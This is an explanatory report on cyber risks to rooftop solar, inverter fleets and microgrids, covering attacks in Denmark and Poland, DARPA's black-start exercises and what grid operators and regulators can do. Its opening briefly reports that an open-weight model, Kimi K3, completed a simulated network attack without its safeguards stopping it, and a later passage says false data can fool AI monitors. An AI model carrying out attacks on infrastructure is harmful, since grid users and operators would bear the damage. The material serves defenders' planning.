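Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that came out in July and whose weights are now public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. It still completed a simulated network attack, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying.

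*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, also found rapid progress. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of Irregular's tests of long operations. Closed models began to solve parts of it early in 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done the same. The best closed models are still more reliable than Kimi K3 in long operations, especially after setbacks.

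That kind of reliability probably matters more at a well-defended plant than at a small site with a factory-set password. The NCSC counts open models among the reasons for the autumn's rise in attacks, so attackers evidently don't need the best model to exploit old weaknesses. Restricting the most capable models may therefore protect large plants more than DERs.

### AI for defenders

Defenders are using AI to find flaws before attackers do. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne says major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The volunteers and companies that develop Linux, which runs on many internet-connected devices, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

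Solar manufacturers may not benefit as quickly. Finding a flaw in an inverter with AI helps defenders only if the manufacturer hears about it and acts. Konstantinou says some manufacturers handle reports properly, but many people who have found flaws in inverters couldn't reach the company. AI could make this worse by producing more reports for companies that already ignore them.

Using AI to respond to attacks is harder. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake at one site can try the next, but a mistake by a defender's AI could stop a working power plant.

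The FBI nevertheless recommends automating basic containment, such as canceling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and having staff review it afterwards. If the defender's software isolates a fleet of inverters by cutting them off from the internet, they keep running on their stored settings. If it switches them off, the defender causes the loss of power that the attacker may have wanted.

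Researchers have begun to build AI defenses specifically for DERs. *Securing the Grid's Edge* (Smith, 2026) describes a $4.2 million project, funded by the US Department of Energy, to find and remove threats to DERs automatically. Georgia Tech leads the project, which appears to be the one the university calls DerGuard. Work began in September 2024, and the University of Illinois joined a few months later. The first phase was due to end in September 2026, though the department could approve a 12-month extension.

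A national laboratory uses AI to map the routes an attacker could take through a system, and the Illinois team tests on physical equipment whether the simulated threats are real. The equipment carries no live power, and programmable logic controllers stand in for inverters. The team couldn't copy any one utility's system, so it interviewed people in the industry and built a generic version. This is a sensible start, but it can't show how well the method would work on a real fleet. The project also focuses on large solar farms, so its results may not carry over to rooftop solar.

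A separate $4.6 million grant funds Phorensics, which Georgia Tech describes as a tool for anticipating attacks and finding out afterwards which weaknesses the attackers used. Investigating afterwards would be valuable at small sites, where owners often mistake attacks for faults.

Defensive AI also brings risks. Saman Zonouz, who leads DerGuard, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid" in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can fool AI systems. If every inverter in a fleet relied on the same AI monitor, an attacker who learned to fool it on one inverter could fool it on all of them, which would be another common-mode failure. Zonouz proposes designing the grid to keep working safely when an AI system fails.

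### Getting fixes to plants and households

As AI uncovers more flaws, owners have more updates to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Attackers also learn of a flaw when its fix is published, and AI can help them turn public information into working scripts sooner. Delays in installing updates therefore become more dangerous.

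At a staffed plant, an engineer reads each update notice and decides how urgent it is. Installation may have to wait for a planned shutdown, but until then the engineer can disconnect the affected equipment from outside networks or watch it more closely. A surge of updates strains this process because the same few people have to assess them all.

A household has no such person and depends on the manufacturer's remote updates, which may miss some devices. Suppose a manufacturer has 200,000 inverters of 5 kW and its update reaches 95 percent of them. The other 10,000 could still produce 50 MW in full sun. That is too little to matter to continental Europe's reserve, but more than the exposed capacity in the Oahu study. Some of the 10,000 will have missed the update because they are offline, which also makes them hard for attackers to reach.

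AI can speed up writing a fix, but it can't make a manufacturer issue one or support an old model. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to make manufacturers more responsible for both. Its rules on reporting flaws took effect in September 2026, and full enforcement begins in December 2027, a year from now. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by seven months or less, so they may match today's closed models before full enforcement begins.

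## Islanding and microgrids as a defense

Some inverters and controllers will miss their updates, so some attacks will succeed. Islanding can keep essential services running when that happens, and the Lovinses counted it among the main benefits of decentralizing. But islanding requires equipment that most small solar systems lack, and separating from the grid doesn't remove an intruder from the computers inside the island.

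### Two meanings of "island"

In electrical islanding, a building or district disconnects from the grid and supplies its own power. Security staff also use "island mode" to mean that a company cuts its control systems off from the internet and other outside networks while its equipment stays connected to the grid.

Disconnecting from the grid protects a hospital from a blackout outside, but intruders can still reach it if it keeps its internet connection. A wind farm can shut out remote intruders by cutting its internet connection, but if it stays on the grid, it will normally stop when the grid fails.

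### Denmark, May 2023

The Danish case mostly involved the second kind of island. Attackers got into 22 companies that run parts of Denmark's energy infrastructure by exploiting flaws in one brand of firewall, according to a report by SektorCERT, the sector's cybersecurity center (covered in Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*). The manufacturer had released a fix for the first flaw in April, but many companies had not installed it.

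On 11 May, attackers tried to break into 16 companies and succeeded at 11. They attacked all 16 at once, so no victim could warn the others. SektorCERT noticed the attacks because it has sensors on its members' networks. Its analysts worked into the night with the companies and their suppliers to secure all 11.

A second wave began on 22 May. The affected organizations disconnected from the internet and went into island mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure*.

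Press reports disagree about what island mode meant. The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* says several companies had to leave the main electric grid. doi.dk's *The largest cyber attack against energy infrastructure in Denmark ever thwarted* (2023) says they disconnected their IT systems and ran their facilities by hand. The second version is more likely, because The Record also describes one company going into island operation by cutting its internet connection. In addition, SektorCERT's sensors cover local grid companies, which would black out their own customers if they left the main grid without enough generation.

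The Record reports that in the last wave, the affected organizations could no longer monitor three remote sites and had to operate them manually. Manual operation takes staff, and an aggregator couldn't provide enough to do the same at 10,000 homes.

None of the attacks affected the Danish power grid's operation, according to Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks*. It is less clear how much harm the disconnections prevented. The technology chief of Green Power Denmark said the attacks were the closest hostile actors had come to being able to turn off Denmark's electricity, heat and water. SektorCERT credits its quick response with saving the infrastructure. But Forescout's *Analysis of energy sector cyberattacks in Denmark and Ukraine* found that the two waves were unrelated, and that the second was part of a mass campaign against unpatched firewalls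 everywhere. The second-wave attackers did use Danish firewalls to attack targets in the United States and Hong Kong. If that was all they wanted, disconnecting stopped the misuse but may not have prevented a blackout.

SektorCERT also concluded that an attack on one of Denmark's many small energy companies may not matter much to the country, but that attacks are dangerous when many of the companies have the same weakness, as they did here.

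Danish authorities have since advised smaller businesses in general to disconnect from the internet during a cyberattack, doi.dk's *Board* (2025) reports.

### How a microgrid separates and returns

A microgrid usually joins the main grid at a single circuit breaker. A relay there measures voltage and frequency and opens the breaker if either strays too far for too long. Staff can also open the breaker in advance if they expect trouble.

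Once the breaker is open, one local source has to set the microgrid's frequency and voltage, and the others match it. This source can be a diesel or gas generator, or a battery with a grid-forming inverter, which produces its own steady alternating current. With a suitable battery, the lights may only flicker. If the microgrid has only a diesel generator to rely on, the power is usually off for several seconds while the engine starts.

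Supply inside the island then has to match demand. A microgrid that was importing 300 kW when the breaker opened is now 300 kW short. Its controller draws more from the battery or generator and sheds load, disconnecting the least important equipment first, in an order the owner chose beforehand. If the microgrid was exporting, the controller reduces generation or charges the battery.

Before the island can reconnect, its controller has to resynchronize it with the main grid by adjusting its frequency and voltage until they match the grid's and the peaks of the two voltage waves coincide. The controller then closes the breaker. Closing it at the wrong moment can send a damaging surge through generators, so a separate relay normally keeps the breaker from closing until the two sides match.

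### Why most rooftop systems shut down

Most rooftop inverters are grid-following, which means they can't set frequency and voltage themselves. They match the grid's existing wave and stop when it disappears. Safety rules also generally require them to disconnect within about two seconds of an outage, so that a house doesn't keep feeding a line that repair crews believe is dead. The Lovinses complained about this design in 1982.

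Even without the rule, panels alone could not reliably power a house. Their output drops when a cloud passes, and a refrigerator's motor briefly draws several times its normal current when it starts. To keep its power on during an outage, a house needs a battery, a grid-forming inverter, and a switch that disconnects it from the grid so that it doesn't endanger repair crews. Some homes with batteries lack the rest of this equipment.

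A home with ordinary solar panels still loses power in a blackout, so a country can have millions of rooftop systems and very few potential islands.

### How long a hospital could last

Suppose a hospital uses 500 kW on average, of which 200 kW is essential: operating rooms, intensive care, refrigeration for medicines, and some lighting. It has 200 kW of solar panels, a battery that holds 1,000 kWh, and 6,000 liters of diesel. At 3.5 kWh per liter, the diesel can produce 21,000 kWh, so the hospital starts with 22,000 kWh of stored energy. The hours it can last are:

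hours = stored energy ÷ (average load − average solar output)

On a sunny summer day, the panels produce 1,200 kWh, an average of 50 kW over 24 hours. At full load, the hospital draws 450 kW from its stored energy and lasts 49 hours. If it powers only essential loads, it draws 150 kW from its stored energy and lasts 147 hours, or about six days. The table also covers a dark winter week, when the panels average only 5 kW, and a case in which the generator fails at sunset.

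| Situation | Full load, 500 kW | Essential load, 200 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, all equipment working | 49 hours | 147 hours |
| Dark winter week, all equipment working | 44 hours | 113 hours |
| Generator fails at sunset, battery only | 2 hours | 5 hours |

Shedding load triples the summer figure, while the panels make little difference at full load. Nearly all the stored energy is diesel, so a working generator and fuel deliveries matter most. The load-shedding system matters almost as much, because the hospital would lose 98 of its 147 hours if an attacker disabled it and staff didn't disconnect equipment by hand.

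Actual hospital solar systems can be much smaller. UNITED24 Media's *Kharkiv Trauma Hospital Installs Solar Plant to Withstand Blackouts in War Zone* describes a hospital that treats around 600 patients a day and has 52.55 kW of panels, a 48 kW inverter and a 38.4 kWh battery. At the inverter's full output, the battery would last 48 minutes. It can run selected equipment or cover the gap until a generator starts, but it can't run a hospital overnight.

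### Local generation in Ukraine

Small buildings do better. A clinic in Myrotske, near Kyiv, can run for 36 hours without the grid on a system with 15 kW of solar panels, according to the World Bank's *Ukraine's Health Clinics Use Solar Power to Overcome Electrical Outages* (2025). The bank helped pay for the system and had counted 130 such installations at Ukrainian clinics by November 2025.

In Ukraine, the threat has been mostly physical. Missiles and drones have caused far more outages than the attacks on control systems.

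The city of Mykolaiv has a system of solar plants and cogeneration (CHP) units that serves more than single buildings. Ukrinform's *“Energy island” launched in Mykolaiv, covering 65% of critical infrastructure* quotes Vitalii Kim, head of the regional administration, as saying the system can supply 65 percent of the city's critical infrastructure during blackouts. The goal is 91 percent. Kim said the city had already used the system twice, when shelling threatened to shut off heating everywhere. The 65 percent figure comes from Kim's administration, which is promoting the project. In an eastern suburb, a small off-grid solar field has kept drinking water flowing since 2025, as Hockenos (2026) reports in *In Ukraine, distributed renewables foil Russia’s assaults*.

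Zhytomyr, a city west of Kyiv, is a more disputed case. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv misses its deadline as Zhytomyr shows how to outlast Russian strikes* credits local generation with keeping the city's lights on longer than Kyiv's in January 2026. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, the former head of the national grid operator Ukrenergo, rejects this in UNN's *Zhytomyr's energy independence is a myth*. He says that the city uses 250 to 300 MW, that its cogeneration units supply only a few of those megawatts, and that it would lose power if it left the main grid. He attributes its good record in past blackouts to a local operator that ignored orders to disconnect customers, at the expense of other cities.

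Kudrytskyi is clearly right that the city could not run alone. Euromaidan Press lists 5 MW of cogeneration across the whole region and another 11.5 MW from a private investor. Even if all of it served the city, it would cover only about 6 percent of demand. But according to the analysis of New York's 1977 blackout that the Lovinses cited, essential services account for several percent of a city's demand. Zhytomyr's generators might therefore be able to run its water pumps and hospitals, if the wiring allows operators to supply only those. Kudrytskyi doesn't oppose local generation. He says Ukraine has built about 600 MW of new capacity against a shortage of 7,000 MW and needs much more.

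A country can have generating equipment that isn't ready to use. Helme (2026), in *Chernivtsi Oblast commissions three mini power plants to keep heat on*, reports that three new units totaling 3.9 MW had entered service in that region, but that in March, 41 percent of 137 donated units tracked across Ukraine had not entered service.

Euromaidan Press extends the lesson from missiles to cyberwarfare, where the evidence is weaker. An army needs roughly one missile for each generator, so dozens of scattered generators are expensive to destroy. But if the generators share a controller design, a hacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them with little more effort than attacking one. More than 2,000 backup power units serve Ukrainian health facilities, and hundreds of them are the same model of Tesla home battery, according to Direct Relief's *As Ukraine’s Energy Grid Struggles, a Life-Saving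 Reserve Kicks In* (2025). Using one model makes it easier to train technicians, but a single flaw could disable all the units of that model at once.

Ukraine's experience also applies to cyberattacks that affect only the main grid. The clinic in Myrotske has 36 hours of power whether a missile or a hacker caused the outage, as long as its own equipment still works.

### Restarting a hacked grid on Plum Island

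Between 2017 and 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested grid recovery with the attacker still in the system. Its program, Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS), assumed that hackers had already caused a blackout. The goal was a black start, which means restarting a dead grid without outside power.

A black start works by expanding an island. Large power plants need electricity to start, so crews begin with a small diesel or gas generator and use it to energize lines and substations one after another until they reach the next plant. Engineers call this route a cranking path.

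According to *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), a DARPA program built a working grid of small substations on Plum Island, an isolated site off Long Island, New York. Volunteers from utilities tried to restore power there while a team of hackers tried to stop them. DARPA reports seven exercises in all.

*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes a November 2018 exercise set a month into an imaginary blackout, after the backup batteries at plants and substations had drained. One of the two mock utilities had orders to keep a particular building powered at all costs. At first it did this by assuming that no computer could be trusted and sending workers to operate switches by hand.

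By the sixth day, the two utilities had built a path between their systems but were struggling to synchronize them, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. Some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised, and researchers sometimes mistook normal grid activity for an attack. The organizers also released a data wiper, which forced the teams to rebuild much of their network configuration. Newman (2018) reports in *The Hail Mary Plan to Restart a Hacked US Electric Grid* that an attack the next day opened the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the crews had to start over.

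In another exercise, the defenders restored power across the island, but the grid collapsed again moments later. Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* also reports that attackers falsified readings so that a closed breaker appeared to be open. The teams learned to clean each substation of malware before connecting it to the rest. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), by an engineer whose organization took part, explains that restored equipment could be reinfected almost immediately if it was connected to anything still infected.

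The teams improved over time. In the final exercise, in October 2020, utility staff and National Guard members ran the new tools, which researchers had run in earlier exercises. DARPA considers this proof that the tools can catch threats on a grid, but it paid for the tools and gives no success rate. The hackers were also people working at human speed. The US Department of Energy continues the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse, according to the Idaho National Laboratory.

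The results for islanding are mixed. Crews could supply one important building early on, using simple manual methods and a small generator. Most of their trouble came when they tried to join islands together, which a grid must do to recover. An island may therefore need to run much longer after a cyberattack than after a storm, because reconnecting it safely takes more time.

### When the intruder is inside the island

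A microgrid adds a controller to sites that previously had none. The controller is a computer that disconnects the microgrid from the main grid, sheds load and reconnects it, and it often has a network connection for maintenance. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite research demonstrating ways to attack inverter-based microgrids and their supporting control and communication systems.

Owners can reduce this risk by making sure the island works without its controller. Hospital staff who have practiced can open the main breaker, start a generator and disconnect equipment by hand. A neighborhood microgrid with nobody on duty does not have this fallback.

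Malware that arrived before the separation is harder to deal with. Opening the breaker stops the flow of electricity but leaves data connections in place, so operators have to cut those too. Even that won't help if an attacker has already changed an inverter's settings or planted software that acts without further instructions, and staff may not be able to tell whether this has happened. DARPA noted in 2021 that grid devices generally didn't support forensics, the collection of evidence about an intrusion, and that responders had no good way to examine or fix an infected device. Staff could instead swap in a clean spare controller or restore the original settings from a trusted copy, if they have one.

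### Thin reserves and the grid outside

An island also loses the main grid's inertia and reserves. If a cloud covers the hospital's panels at noon, the hospital can lose up to 200 kW, 40 percent of its full load, within a minute or so. The battery can fill that gap, but it can't replace the generator for longer than the two hours shown in the table. Large grids hold enough reserve to replace their biggest units. The hospital could do the same by buying a second generator, but that generator would sit idle almost all year.

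When many microgrids separate at once to protect their own customers, they can make outages more likely for everyone else on the grid. If 500 microgrids, each exporting 2 MW, separated within a few seconds, the main grid would lose 1,000 MW, as much as when a large plant fails. A faulty relay setting shared by many microgrids could cause this without any attack.

If the microgrids were each importing 2 MW instead, disconnecting them would cut demand by 1,000 MW, which would help a grid that was short of power. It could still do harm if the problem was high voltage, as in Spain in 2025, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage. Operators therefore need to know whether microgrids are importing or exporting power before encouraging them to disconnect, and for small sites they often don't know.

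### Whether local control resists attack by design

Supporters of microgrids sometimes make the stronger claim that well-designed local controls give microgrids some inherent resistance to cyberattack. A common method called droop control provides a sound engineering reason to take this claim seriously. Each source measures the island's frequency and raises its output when the frequency falls, so the sources can share a load without exchanging messages.

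Suppose an island has a 100 kW battery and a 200 kW battery, and each is set to go from zero to full output as frequency falls by 1 Hz. If demand rises by 60 kW, the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz, so the smaller battery supplies 20 kW more and the larger one 40 kW more. A slower controller, which usually does need communication, then brings the frequency back to normal. If an attacker disables that controller, the island runs slightly off its normal frequency but keeps its power.

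This protects against the loss of communications or a central controller, and the German wind turbines and Polish farms similarly kept generating without contact. It does not protect against an attacker who takes over the local devices. Droop settings are software, and anyone who can change them remotely can make the batteries respond too strongly, too weakly or in the wrong direction. At the smaller Polish heat plant, attackers took over the controllers, and a turbine stopped.

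A microgrid's resistance to cyberattack also comes from local control, which a microgrid doesn't necessarily have. If one company's cloud controlled every microgrid in a region, they could all fail together.

### Which harms islanding limits

Islanding mainly limits how long people go without essential services. The hospital in the example could have run at full load through the six-hour Ukrainian blackout of 2015 and the longest outages in Spain and Portugal, which lasted 16 hours. It would have needed regular fuel deliveries to last through the month-long blackout imagined on Plum Island. Homes and businesses outside the microgrid would have stayed without power in all three cases.

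Islanding does not stop intrusions, and the extra controllers may give attackers more ways in. It can protect equipment from large voltage swings on the main grid, but not from malicious commands sent to the equipment. The attackers in Poland damaged substation controllers beyond repair while the farms kept generating, and a local power source would not have protected those controllers. If the damaged device is the only grid-forming inverter or the generator's controller, the site may not be able to form an island.

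## What grid operators should plan for

Grid operators already prepare for the failure of their largest plants. The attacks and simulations so far suggest five more situations to plan for, each involving many small sites. Three of them happened in Poland on one day. The other two are a fleet-wide shutdown and a fleet-wide change of settings, and attackers have not yet caused either on a scale that affected a grid.

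| Situation | Warning signs | First response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators lose contact with many sites that keep generating | Readings from many sites stop together, while frequency and power flows stay normal | Leave the sites running, estimate their output and try backup channels | Reconnect the largest sites first |
| One controller's whole fleet disconnects | Frequency falls though no plant has failed, and demand seems to jump in many districts | Let automatic reserves act, and have the controller block outgoing commands | Bring devices back in stages |
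| Settings are wrong across a fleet | Odd voltages or shutdowns at sites with one brand of inverter | Freeze updates and correct voltage with the operator's own equipment | Restore the defaults stored in each device |
| Attackers destroy field controllers | Controllers go silent and don't restart | Cut the site's outside connections and send staff | Install spares, load clean backups and change passwords before reconnecting |
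| Attackers hit central and scattered sites on the same day | Unexplained faults at several companies within hours | Assume the faults are connected, and staff the central sites first | Check each part for malware before joining it to the rest |

### Sites that go silent but keep generating

The worst mistake here would be to shut down farms that are working normally. An operator can estimate their output from the weather and measurements elsewhere on the network. If the 30 Polish farms were producing 1,200 MW, a 20 percent error in the estimate would be 240 MW, which ordinary reserves can cover.

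A windy or sunny day with little demand is harder, because the operator may need the farms to produce less but can't send them the command. The operator then needs a second communication channel, staff who can drive to the larger farms, or other plants it can turn down.

Devices can also follow a safe default while they are out of contact, but a badly chosen default makes an attack worse. In 2022, an attack on modems cut the satellite link to 11 GW of German turbines. If those turbines had been programmed to stop when they lost contact, the grid would have lost up to 11 GW, more than three times continental Europe's fast reserve. It is safer for a device to keep following its stored settings. If contact hasn't returned after several hours, it could reduce its output slowly, with each site starting at a different time.

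### A fleet that switches off together

Operators that size their reserve to the largest plant failure should count the largest shared controller too:

reserve needed = the larger of (largest plant failure, largest fleet's output at that hour)

On a hypothetical island, the largest plant produces 180 MW and one manufacturer's cloud controls 48,000 rooftop systems of 5 kW each. The island needs 180 MW of reserve at night but up to 240 MW at noon. If the extra 60 MW costs €10 per megawatt for each of eight hours a day, the total is about €1.75 million a year, or €36 for each home with a system. Charging the manufacturer for the extra reserve would give the company a reason to split its fleet between two isolated control systems.

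The same rule would be unaffordable in continental Europe, where DNV estimates that several manufacturers can each reach more than 10 GW. Operators there depend on limits on remote control, such as caps on the capacity per controller. Random switching delays help with the first few seconds. If a fleet producing 7.2 GW switches off evenly over 15 minutes, the grid loses only 240 MW in the first 30 seconds. But slower reserves still have to replace the full 7.2 GW by the end of the 15 minutes, and no European operator holds that much for a single failure.

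Control-room staff may not at first recognize a cyberattack that shuts off rooftop solar. Many of them see rooftop solar only as reduced demand, so losing it looks like a sudden rise in consumption. They need to know which manufacturers have large fleets of solar equipment in their area, and to have a phone number at each company that someone will answer at any hour.

Bringing the fleet back online can cause a second disturbance. Under IEEE 1547, the main American standard for connecting DERs, inverters by default wait five minutes after voltage and frequency return to normal, then raise their output gradually. This works well after an ordinary outage, but after an attack the manufacturer first has to make sure the intruder has lost access, or the intruder may switch the fleet off again.

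### Wrong settings across a fleet

Germany has already had to correct the settings on a large fleet of solar inverters, though no attack was involved. Its rules once required inverters to disconnect when grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while there were few of them, but by about 2011 a modest surplus of power could have disconnected gigawatts of solar generation at once. The System Stability Ordinance of 2012 required changes at roughly 315,000 systems and gave grid operators until the end of 2014 to finish the last group. An attacker could create a similar problem much faster than technicians could fix it.

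Wrong settings may have no visible effect until the grid is under stress, so operators have to look for them. If an attacker has altered 5 percent of a large fleet, checking 59 inverters at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered inverter. If only 1 percent are altered, the same chance requires 299 checks. Technicians should do some of these checks in person, because an inverter with malicious software could report its old settings when checked remotely.

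The operator can keep voltage within limits for a while by adjusting transformers and its own reactive-power equipment. It shouldn't let the manufacturer send corrections through the cloud until someone has confirmed that the cloud hasn't been compromised. The best preparation is a protected copy of the approved settings inside each inverter that remote commands can't overwrite and the owner can restore with a switch. Much of today's equipment lacks this, including most of the home inverters NIST tested.

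### Replacing destroyed controllers

The time needed to visit sites grows with their number, so crews can regain more capacity by visiting a few large sites than many small ones. If a crew can restore one 40 MW farm a day, five crews would restore 30 farms in six days and regain control of 1,200 MW. If a technician can visit four homes a day, 50 technicians would need 50 working days to reach 10,000 homes with a combined capacity of 50 MW. Operators should therefore plan to send people to commercial sites and insist that household equipment be able to recover without a visit.

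Denmark has an unusually specific list of what such plans should contain. In March 2025, the Danish energy agency, Energistyrelsen, issued an order, *Bekendtgørelse om modstandsdygtighed og beredskab i energisektoren*, that requires energy companies to write down how they would switch to manual operation and isolate their industrial control systems. They must also describe how quickly they could get spare parts and staff, how long each computer system can be down, and how they would restore it from backup.

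Companies can't assume a supplier will have enough spares. An attack on one model of controller creates demand for that model everywhere at once, and a distributor that sells a few a month may have none left by the second day. Neighboring companies could share a stock of spares. If 300 farms in a region use the same controller, 30 spares would cover an attack as large as the Polish one and cost far less than a spare for each farm.

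Before reconnecting a replacement controller, staff have to change the password and install current software, because a new controller with the old password is as easy to destroy as the one it replaced. They also need a copy of the site's configuration that attackers can't reach from the network, and they should try loading it onto a spare at least once a year. The smaller Polish heat plant kept its customers warm partly because staff had working backups of the programs in its controllers.

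### Large and small sites on the same day

A combined attack makes each of the other problems harder because the same crews have to deal with all of them. Suppose a distribution company has ten crews, which together could restore 30 disabled farms in three days. If the company has also lost its control center and needs eight crews to operate substations by hand, the remaining two would take 15 days to restore the farms. The company should decide beforehand that substations come first, since customers lose power when those fail, while the farms may still be generating.

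Staff also have to notice that the faults are related. In Poland, staff at the smaller heat plant blamed a contractor, and they would not have learned about the farms from their own control room. One organization, such as a national response team, should collect reports of unexplained faults on the day they occur, including those that look like accidents.

Operators may then have to cut connections between sites quickly. Guidance from Britain's NCSC and its partners includes establishing an isolation plan, according to *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, an article in the magazine of ASIS International, a security professionals' association. Without a plan, an operator could cut the wrong link and be unable to see sites that are working. The Danish order asks companies to state in advance how, and under what conditions, they would isolate their systems.

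Reserves may not be enough on such a day, because losing a 1,000 MW plant and a 2,500 MW fleet together would exceed continental Europe's 3,000 MW reserve. Holding reserve for every combination would cost too much, so operators should plan to cut off some customers and make sure the relays that do this automatically don't disconnect hospitals and water pumps. Microgrids can help those sites, though most of the sites don't have one.

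Operators need practice to restart a grid after it collapses. DARPA's exercises on Plum Island showed how a restored section can fail again when crews connect it to one that is still infected. In Denmark, companies in the top two of five levels must rehearse restoring their most critical computer systems every year. An operator could go further by rehearsing with false readings on its screens and half its staff assigned elsewhere.

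### Preventive measures, in order of evidence

**Operators should take control interfaces off the public internet.** This recommendation has the most evidence behind it, because attackers reached both the Polish farms and the American water systems through internet-exposed equipment. After the Polish attack, a US alert reproduced as *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* urged infrastructure companies with vulnerable devices at the edge of their networks to act immediately. A private network is safer only if it restricts contact between its devices, as the attack on the smaller heat plant showed.

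**Operators should plan to end default and shared passwords.** In Poland, the display computers that survived were the ones without the usual password, which is close to a controlled comparison. A unique password for each device costs a manufacturer very little and removes much of the advantage an attacker gets from identical sites.

**Operators should require a second proof of identity for remote access.** The remote-access accounts at the Polish farms and the large heat plant lacked this. It probably would have helped, but there is no public case of it stopping an attack at an energy site. It also does nothing against a flaw that bypasses the login. *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that a flaw in the manufacturer's cloud gave access even to administrator accounts, so a careful customer could not have prevented it.

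Software that logs in to other software can't enter a code from a phone. For these machine accounts, the FBI recommends temporary credentials that permit only a specific task. For example, an aggregator's connection to an inverter cloud could be allowed to charge and discharge batteries for the next hour but not to change voltage settings.

Devices should leave the factory already set to check that software updates come from the manufacturer, since few owners will ever look for the setting. Some of the controllers that attackers destroyed in Poland had this check, but according to CERT Polska, owners had to turn it on, and none had. The check also had a flaw, which the manufacturer later fixed, that could have let attackers bypass it.

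**Monitoring for unusual fleet-wide commands** has the least evidence behind it, because no publicly known attack has used such a command to disturb a grid, but it could prevent the most damage. An aggregator that normally changes its fleet's output by 50 MW at a time could hold any command to change it by more than 100 MW until a second employee approves it. The limit needs to allow for real emergencies, when a grid operator may want the whole fleet to respond within seconds. The approval requirement should also cover changes to settings and software, which are rarely so urgent.

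The FBI says AI-enabled attacks quickly chain together several minor mistakes, so it advises companies to first fix whatever lies on a path to critical systems instead of working down a list sorted by severity score. This advice makes particular sense for solar, because severity scores don't reflect how many megawatts a product controls. The FBI also recommends automated testing, since occasional tests by people mainly show how well a network resists attackers who work at human speed.

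### Who has to act, and who pays

Households get a lot of the advice. SolarPower Europe wants installers and users of small systems to set strong passwords and install updates, according to PV Tech's *Calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures for European solar*. In October 2026, Germany's federal information security agency warned that managing home solar through a phone app is dangerous as well as convenient, as Maretycz, in *Niemcy ostrzegają*, reports. The advice is reasonable, but a plan that needs millions of homeowners to follow it will fail at many of their homes. The companies involved can do much more:

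| Who | What only they can do well | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Secure the cloud, ship unique passwords, verify updates, store safe defaults | Buyers, through the price of the inverter |
| Installer | Keep the device off the public internet, enter the right settings, close old accounts | The owner, as part of installation |
| Aggregator | Limit and monitor fleet-wide commands | Its customers, through smaller payments |
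| Grid operator | Hold reserves, keep spares and crews, rehearse a restart | All electricity customers, through network charges |
| Regulator | Set minimum duties and check them | Taxpayers, or fees on the industry |

Companies and their customers pay most of the cost of prevention, while all electricity users share the cost of a blackout. A manufacturer that spends less on security can sell cheaper inverters and won't bear most of the damage if something goes wrong. This is a reason to make security a condition of sale. Otherwise, the public can end up paying for repairs, as in the German settings problem, where electricity customers, including those without solar panels, paid for most of the correction through network charges and a renewable energy surcharge.

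Switzerland's national cybersecurity test center analyzed the risks of solar systems, and *Cyber flaws in solar systems pose risks to Swiss power grid* (Klee, 2026) describes experts' warnings that weaknesses in key components could expose the grid to disruption. In its response, *Stromnetz und Cybersicherheit*, the solar trade association Swissolar supports binding standards for inverters, energy management systems, manufacturers' clouds and remote maintenance. Swissolar wants these standards soon because the country is still adding solar quickly.

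### Where the rules begin

Existing rules use very different measures of size. The table shows the main ones as of late 2026.

| Rule | Where it begins | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NERC cybersecurity standards, North America | Solar plants of 75 MW or more, connected at 100 kV or more | Binding security measures |
| NERC registration of smaller inverter-based plants | Roughly 20 MW | Eight operations and planning standards, none on cybersecurity |
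| IEEE 1547, mainly United States | No minimum size | Technical behavior of DERs, binding where a state or utility adopts it; its security guide, IEEE 1547.3, is voluntary |
| NIS2, European Union | Generally companies with 50 staff, or with turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | Risk management and incident reporting, through national laws |
| EU electricity cybersecurity code | Companies that score high enough on an index of their effect on cross-border electricity | Risk assessments and security controls, arriving in stages since 2024 |
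| Cyber Resilience Act, European Union | No minimum size; covers connected products | Reporting of exploited flaws since September 2026; secure design and updates from December 2027 |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations, United Kingdom | Generators of 2 GW or more in Great Britain | Risk management and incident reporting |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, Australia | Generators of 30 MW or more that connect to a wholesale market | Risk management and incident reporting |

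Most of these thresholds apply to a single site or company, so they miss capacity that has many owners but is run through one controller. Thirteen solar plants just below NERC's 75 MW threshold, or 33 just below Australia's 30 MW threshold, can together produce about 1,000 MW. Dragos adds that DER projects often have tight budgets, which limits what their owners spend on security when no rule requires it.

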